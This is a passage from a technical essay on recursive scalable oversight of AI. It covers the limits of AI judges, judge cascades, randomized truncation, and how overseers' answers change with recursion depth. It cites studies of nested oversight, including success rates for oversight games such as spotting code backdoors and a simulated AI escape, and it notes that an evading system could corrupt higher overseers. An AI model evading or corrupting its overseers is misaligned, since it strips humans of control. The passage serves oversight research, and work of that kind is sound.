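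Judges may not reach even that level when they evaluate the newest models. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that, for yes/no scores, no unbiased method can save more than half the expert labels if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model is right. The result covers any method that treats the scores as a black box, however many AI ratings it uses. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

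A judge can therefore agree with the truth often and still save no labels. If a model is right 90% of the time, for example, a judge that approves every answer is also right 90% of the time. Uncorrected scores can even rank the best model last. Suppose several models answer yes/no questions, and each gets right everything the judge gets right, plus some more. Each extra correct answer is then a disagreement with the judge, which lowers the model's score.

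This limit applies when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees, which is the situation recursive oversight is meant for. Dorner and colleagues allow that the limit could be avoided if judging an answer is much easier than producing it. Debate and amplification are designed to make it so.

The experts' own mistakes are a separate problem. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if developers treat human labels as the truth, they measure only how well the AI judge agrees with the labelers. The paper's correction for human errors requires known human error rates and assumes that the AI judge's errors are independent of the human ones, conditional on the truth. Someone would have to measure those error rates against judgments more accurate than the experts' own.

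### A ladder of judges

*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade in which a cheap judge scores many cases, a better judge corrects it on fewer, and a person corrects the better judge on fewer still. The number of cases at each level is fixed in advance, as in multilevel Monte Carlo.

Drawing the depth separately for each case turns the cascade into a Russian roulette estimator with two increments. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the scores from the cheap and the better judge, and let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the probabilities of reaching the better judge and the person. Then

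$$Z = G_1 + \frac{I_1}{P_1}\,(G_2 - G_1) + \frac{I_2}{P_2}\,(H - G_2),$$

where $I_1$ and $I_2$ are 1 if the case gets that far and 0 otherwise. Every case that reaches the person has also been through the better judge. Applying the earlier formula for the best stopping rule to this ladder is a new derivation.

To continue the example, suppose the better judge is an AI debate that costs one-twentieth as much as a person and gives the wrong verdict on 1% of cases:

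| Design | Share of cases that people review | Cost for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| people only | 100% | 100% |
| cheap judge and people | 5% | 29% |
| cheap judge, debate and people | 2.2% | 14% |

In the last row, 20% of cases go to the debate. The saving depends on the debate catching most of the cheap judge's mistakes. If the debate tended to make the same mistakes as the cheap judge and was wrong on 4% of cases, the cost would be 28.5%, barely lower than with no debate.

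Judges can work in combinations instead of a single hierarchy. Cowen-Breen and colleagues calculate which combinations of judges should score the same cases, and how many cases each combination should score within a fixed budget. If the correlations between the judges' scores are known, no other method has a smaller worst-case error. In their experiments, which included judges that debate each other, the method relied on cheap judges when the budget was small and added better ones as the budget grew. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) choose the judges separately for each case and ask experts more often where the judges leave the most uncertainty.

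All of these ladders end with a person or another trusted judge, and the average inherits that judge's mistakes.

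## Do AI systems' answers settle as recursion gets deeper?

Randomized truncation needs increments that shrink quickly with depth, and only experiments can show whether they do. No published study appears to have measured this for a tower of overseers, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 ran AI systems at more than one depth or number of rounds. In some, the answers seem to settle, in others errors accumulate, and in a few the answers may keep changing. All the studies used models weaker than the best of late 2026, which may handle recursion better.

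### Why accuracy does not reveal the increments

A recursive language model can write short programs that call the model again on parts of a long text. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested two models with no recursion, one level of calls, and two levels of calls. One task was to find a phrase hidden in a long text, and the other was to combine information from almost every entry in a dataset.

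| Task and model | No recursion | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| find a phrase, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| find a phrase, Kimi K2 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| combine entries, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| combine entries, Kimi K2 | 86.6% | 60% | 55% |

The second level of recursion never helped, and it was slow. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds to find a phrase without recursion, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. But each percentage comes from a single run of 20 questions, so the drop from 85% to 70% is a difference of three questions. The 0% is also misleading because, according to Wang's notes, DeepSeek had found the answers but wrote long explanations instead of using the required format.

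More questions would make these percentages more reliable but would not reveal the increments. Kimi K2 got two of the 20 phrase-finding questions wrong at both depths. If it missed the same two each time, the extra level may have changed nothing, but if it missed two different ones, four answers changed. The flip rate, the share of questions whose answer goes from right to wrong or wrong to right, could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 20%. The change in accuracy is the share of answers corrected minus the share newly wrong, so its size is only a minimum for the flip rate.

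Researchers report accuracy because they usually want to know whether extra depth is worthwhile, and benchmarks supply the right answers. Deep runs are expensive, so researchers test few depths. Wang used the same 20 questions at every depth, so the saved answers should be enough to count how many answers changed from one depth to the next.

### Answers that settle

Wang's models had no special training in recursion. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to decide when to pass parts of a task to copies of themselves. The agents could delegate up to six levels deep in training and 12 in evaluation. One test was a crafting game in which making an item can require making its ingredients first. The agents trained only on recipes four to six steps deep, but they succeeded 88% of the time on recipes seven to nine steps deep, compared with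 20% for an agent working alone. They took 2.8 times as many steps as the lone agent but finished 2.5 times as fast, because the copies could work simultaneously.

The agents used up to ten levels of recursion, roughly matching the depth of the recipe. Each question here is smaller than the one before, so the increments are zero once the recipe is complete.

The other two tests had lower limits on depth:

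| Task | Depth limit | Depth used | Success or score, recursive and alone | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| questions about long game transcripts | 2 | almost always 1 in successful runs | 0.320 and 0.203 | 14 times |
| research on the web | 4 | 2.9 on average when both methods succeeded, 4 when only the recursive agent did | 40% and 24% | 18 times |

On the web tasks that only the recursive agent solved, it used all four levels it was allowed. A higher limit might have changed more answers, so these results don't show that four levels were enough. Comparing deep runs with shallow ones doesn't isolate the effect of an extra level either, because the agents chose to go deeper on harder tasks.

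When recursion ends by itself, randomized truncation would give the right average but would rarely be necessary. It could be useful if finishing the full tree during training takes too much compute, a problem that Gandhi and colleagues leave open.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closest to measuring a flip rate. One AI model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five combinations of models. In those three, judges who saw only the opening positions and judges who also saw rebuttals gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time, which is a flip rate of 1–6%. Some of those flips may be random variation in the judge.

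This is only one increment, and calculating a rate of shrinkage requires at least two. If the critic's opening had flipped 20% of verdicts and the rebuttals 4%, the ratio would be 1/5. If later levels kept shrinking at that rate, each overseer could consult up to four others. But Elasky and colleagues report the critic's benefit as a gain of 7 to 16 points in macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. We can't calculate from that gain how many verdicts changed.

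A verdict may also be stable because the judge has stopped checking. In one combination where debate did not help, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of the reviewed correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16–31% with one. When there was a critic, the judge often just summarized what the critic had said.

### Settling on a wrong answer

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* measures in more detail how AI answers change between levels of recursive critique. At each level, a model sees two outputs from the level below and gives its own answer. The paper reports how often Qwen2.5 14B was right on questions that were difficult for it, depending on whether those two outputs were right.

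| Level | Both inputs right | One right, one wrong | Both inputs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| critique | 98.4% | 55.5% | 1.1% |
| critique of critiques | 97.1% | 55.7% | 1.6% |
| one level higher | 98.9% | 52.3% | 1.3% |

The next level almost always kept the right answer when both inputs were right, and almost never found it when both were wrong. When the inputs disagreed, it did only slightly better than picking one of them at random. The flip rate in such a tower could fall rapidly because the critics come to agree, whether or not they are right.

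Shared errors make this more likely. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that AI systems with the same weights, training processes and data may make more correlated mistakes than people do. Randomized truncation would only reproduce the wrong answer, as with the tower that answered 150 for 100 + 100.

### Errors that accumulate with depth

In other tasks, every additional step is another chance to fail. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo et al., 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which involves moving a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one mistake per 1,000 moves has less than a 1 in $10^{455}$ chance of completing them all without an error.

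They gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini and repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead. If errors are independent, each move has only one plausible wrong answer, and the error rate is 1 in 1,000, the wrong answer would win the vote on about one move in a billion. The chance of a perfect run would then rise to 99.9%. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake. But the prompt supplied the strategy, so the model did not have to work out how to split up the problem.

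The votes settled quickly even though the chain was long. After the first three rounds, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, but one move took 18 rounds. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format. This mattered because some moves produced the same mistake repeatedly, and voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the votes contain.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each of the $L$ steps in such a chain fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the whole chain fails with probability at most $L\varepsilon$, even if the steps depend on one another. With 100 steps and a 0.1% failure rate per step, that is at most 10%.

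Generating several candidates at each step and selecting among them can reduce $\varepsilon$, but only if the selector does better than chance. Let $\sigma$ be its advantage over chance when comparing a good candidate with a bad one. The bound on its error after $r$ independent comparisons contains the factor $e^{-2r\sigma^2}$. Reducing this factor to 1% takes about 1,440 comparisons if $\sigma$ is 0.04 and about 285 if it is 0.09.

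A selector chose among attempts by Qwen3.6-27B to fix real software bugs. It recovered 24% of the possible improvement without extra information about the code and 40% with it. A selector that does worse than chance would make more mistakes with every repetition.

More depth can therefore make a tower worse. In an invented example, the bottom overseer always knows the right yes/no verdict, and each overseer above passes it on but reverses it by mistake 1% of the time. The top verdict is right about 91% of the time with ten overseers above the bottom one, 57% with 100, and 50% in the limit. Stopping early is better here, because randomized truncation would at best estimate that limit, which contains no information about the right verdict.

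### Nested oversight

Accumulating errors also limit plans in which AI systems oversee their own successors. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) analyse such a chain in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the next overseer if the oversight succeeds. They measure ability with Elo ratings, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point advantage means ten-to-one odds of winning.

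Adding levels makes each step easier but means that more steps have to succeed. In one of their illustrative settings, the strongest system has a 300-point advantage over the first overseer, while between equally capable models the overseer has a 200-point advantage. Their formula gives these results:

| Levels | Chance that each level succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
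| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |
| 10 | 70% | 3% |
| 20 | 73% | 0.2% |

Two levels are best, and the chance of success approaches zero as the number of levels grows. An unbiased estimate of the infinite chain's success rate would average zero, so we couldn't use it to judge whether two levels are good enough.

Engels and colleagues also estimated the success rate for four oversight games, using the best number of levels and a gap of 400 points in general ability. The estimates were:

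- 51.7% for debate;
- 13.5% for Mafia, in which a group has to identify a secret opponent;
- 10.0% for finding backdoors in code;
- 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape.

The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The experiments tested only one overseer against one opponent, and all of these estimates for several levels come from multiplying the chances together. The true success rate could be lower if a system that gets past one overseer then corrupts the next level.

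### Answers that keep changing

In the recursive critique experiments with people, accuracy sometimes approached a limit and sometimes did not. At level 0, participants answered the questions themselves. At higher levels, they judged answers or critiques written by other people or by Qwen2.5-72B. The AI experiments used harder mathematics questions and a different English test.

| Material | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
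|---|---|---|---|---|
| people's work, mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| people's work, English | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| AI's work, mathematics | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| AI's work, English | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

In the first row, the gains are 16.2, 8.1 and 3.1 points, so each gain after the first is at most half the previous one, as in a contraction. In the second row, the last gain is larger than the one before it, and in the other two rows accuracy rises and falls. Each task had 64 questions, so one question is worth 1.6 points and most of the later changes could be chance. Annotators were also assigned to levels at random, so part of each change may reflect differences between annotators.

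The amount of computation required is more encouraging. Each level adds two outputs for the next level to compare, and all higher levels reuse them. Producing one answer at level 1, 2 or 3 therefore takes about 3, 5 or 7 times as much computation, respectively, as answering the question once. For randomized truncation, this means computation grows linearly with depth rather than exponentially, as it would if each level branched into a tree.

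Market making would be well suited to measuring increments. In Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), *From Competition to Coordination*, one copy of a model estimates the probability that a claim is true, and another copy writes an argument meant to move that probability as far as possible. The first copy then gives a new probability, and the exchange repeats for up to ten judgments or until the last three probabilities are within 0.2 of one another.

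The results compare only the accuracy of the first and last judgments. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, Qwen3 8B gained 13.7 points, while GPT-OSS-20B lost 0.9. Without the probabilities in between, readers can't tell whether the changes were shrinking, and the stopping rule doesn't ensure that they were. If a model reports 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, the process stops even though the probability is still rising by 0.10 each time.

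The second copy has an incentive to prevent convergence, like the debater who keeps moving the judge's score up and down. If it succeeded, there would be no limit for randomized truncation to estimate.

An answer can also stay the same for many levels and then change. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, trained a model to test whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. The model fixes the value of one variable and passes the remaining problem to a copy of itself. If an unfinished search counts as "no", the top answer stays "no" until some copy finds a solution, then becomes "yes".

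Suppose this first happens at depth 20. With a fair coin, the Russian roulette estimator returns 0 in all but about one run in a million, and in that run it returns about a million. The estimator is correct on average, but a reliable estimate would take too many runs to be practical. In a pilot study to depth 10, every increment would be zero.

Theory suggests that no fixed number of levels is enough for every problem. Yang and colleagues prove that with a fixed recursion depth, a model can solve only problems that need no more working memory than roughly fits in its context window. With unlimited depth, it can solve any problem that takes up to exponentially many steps in the length of that window. Most complexity theorists believe this is a larger set of problems. The number of levels required can also be exponential.

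Their experiments also show that errors build up in long searches. The model was right on 98% of easy logic problems, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones. It had not seen hard problems in training, and guessing would get 50% of them right. A separate model learned to search positions in Go on a 4 × 4 board. It reproduced the whole search correctly 91.8% of the time on positions like those in its training data and 38.5% on longer searches.

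### Measuring flip rates by depth

None of these experiments provides what a designer would need in order to choose a continuation probability. The following measurement, which is a new proposal, would do so:

1. Choose questions like those the overseers will face, including some with known answers.
2. Run the tower on every question at depths 0, 1, 2 and so on, with the same default answers. Use the same random seeds for overseers in the same position, counting from the top.
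3. Record the answers themselves. For yes/no verdicts, count how often the answer changes from one depth to the next. For numerical scores, average the squared change.
4. Repeat some runs at the same depth with new seeds, to find out how often answers change without any extra depth.
5. Record the number of overseer calls, the amount of text they process and the time taken at each depth.

The average squared change at each level shows how quickly the changes shrink, and the records of work done show how quickly the work grows. As explained earlier, the product of these two rates must be below 1. For example, if the flip rate falls by 60% at each level while the work doubles, the product is $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$. A continuation probability between 0.4 and 0.5 would then keep both the variance and the work finite, if the pattern continued below the deepest level tested.

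The shared seeds are important because random mistakes can hide the shrinkage. Suppose that with independent seeds, each verdict has a 1% chance of being reversed by accident:

| Depths compared | Flip rate due to depth | Observed flip rate with independent seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 20.0% | 21.2% |
| 1 and 2 | 8.0% | 9.7% |
| 2 and 3 | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| 3 and 4 | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| 4 and 5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |

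The observed rate levels off at about 2%, so the answers appear never to settle. People cannot reuse a random seed, so a tower of human overseers would have to reduce this noise another way, such as by averaging several people's scores.

The measurement also needs many more questions than most of these studies used. If the flip rate is 1%, a test with 64 questions has a 53% chance of finding no flips. Finding none in 1,000 questions rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3%. Estimating a rate of 0.5% with a standard error of one-tenth of its value would take about 20,000 questions. The deepest levels are the most expensive to run, and they also need the most questions because flips are rarest there.

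Forcing a system to stop early can distort the result too. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) studied language models that apply the same layers repeatedly. In a model trained at one fixed depth, stopping early made depth appear to contribute about twice as much as it did. Part of the apparent loss arose because the model's output stage was poorly calibrated for depths not used in training. Another 1,000 training steps at randomly chosen depths reduced this part from 29.9% of the loss to 5.1%. The same amount of training at a fixed depth did not help.

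Overseers used to having helpers might similarly do badly when the helpers are suddenly missing, which would make the increments look larger than they need to be. Developers could train the overseers at several depths before measuring them, but would then have to use those same overseers in the final system, because the training could change both the flip rates and the limit answer.
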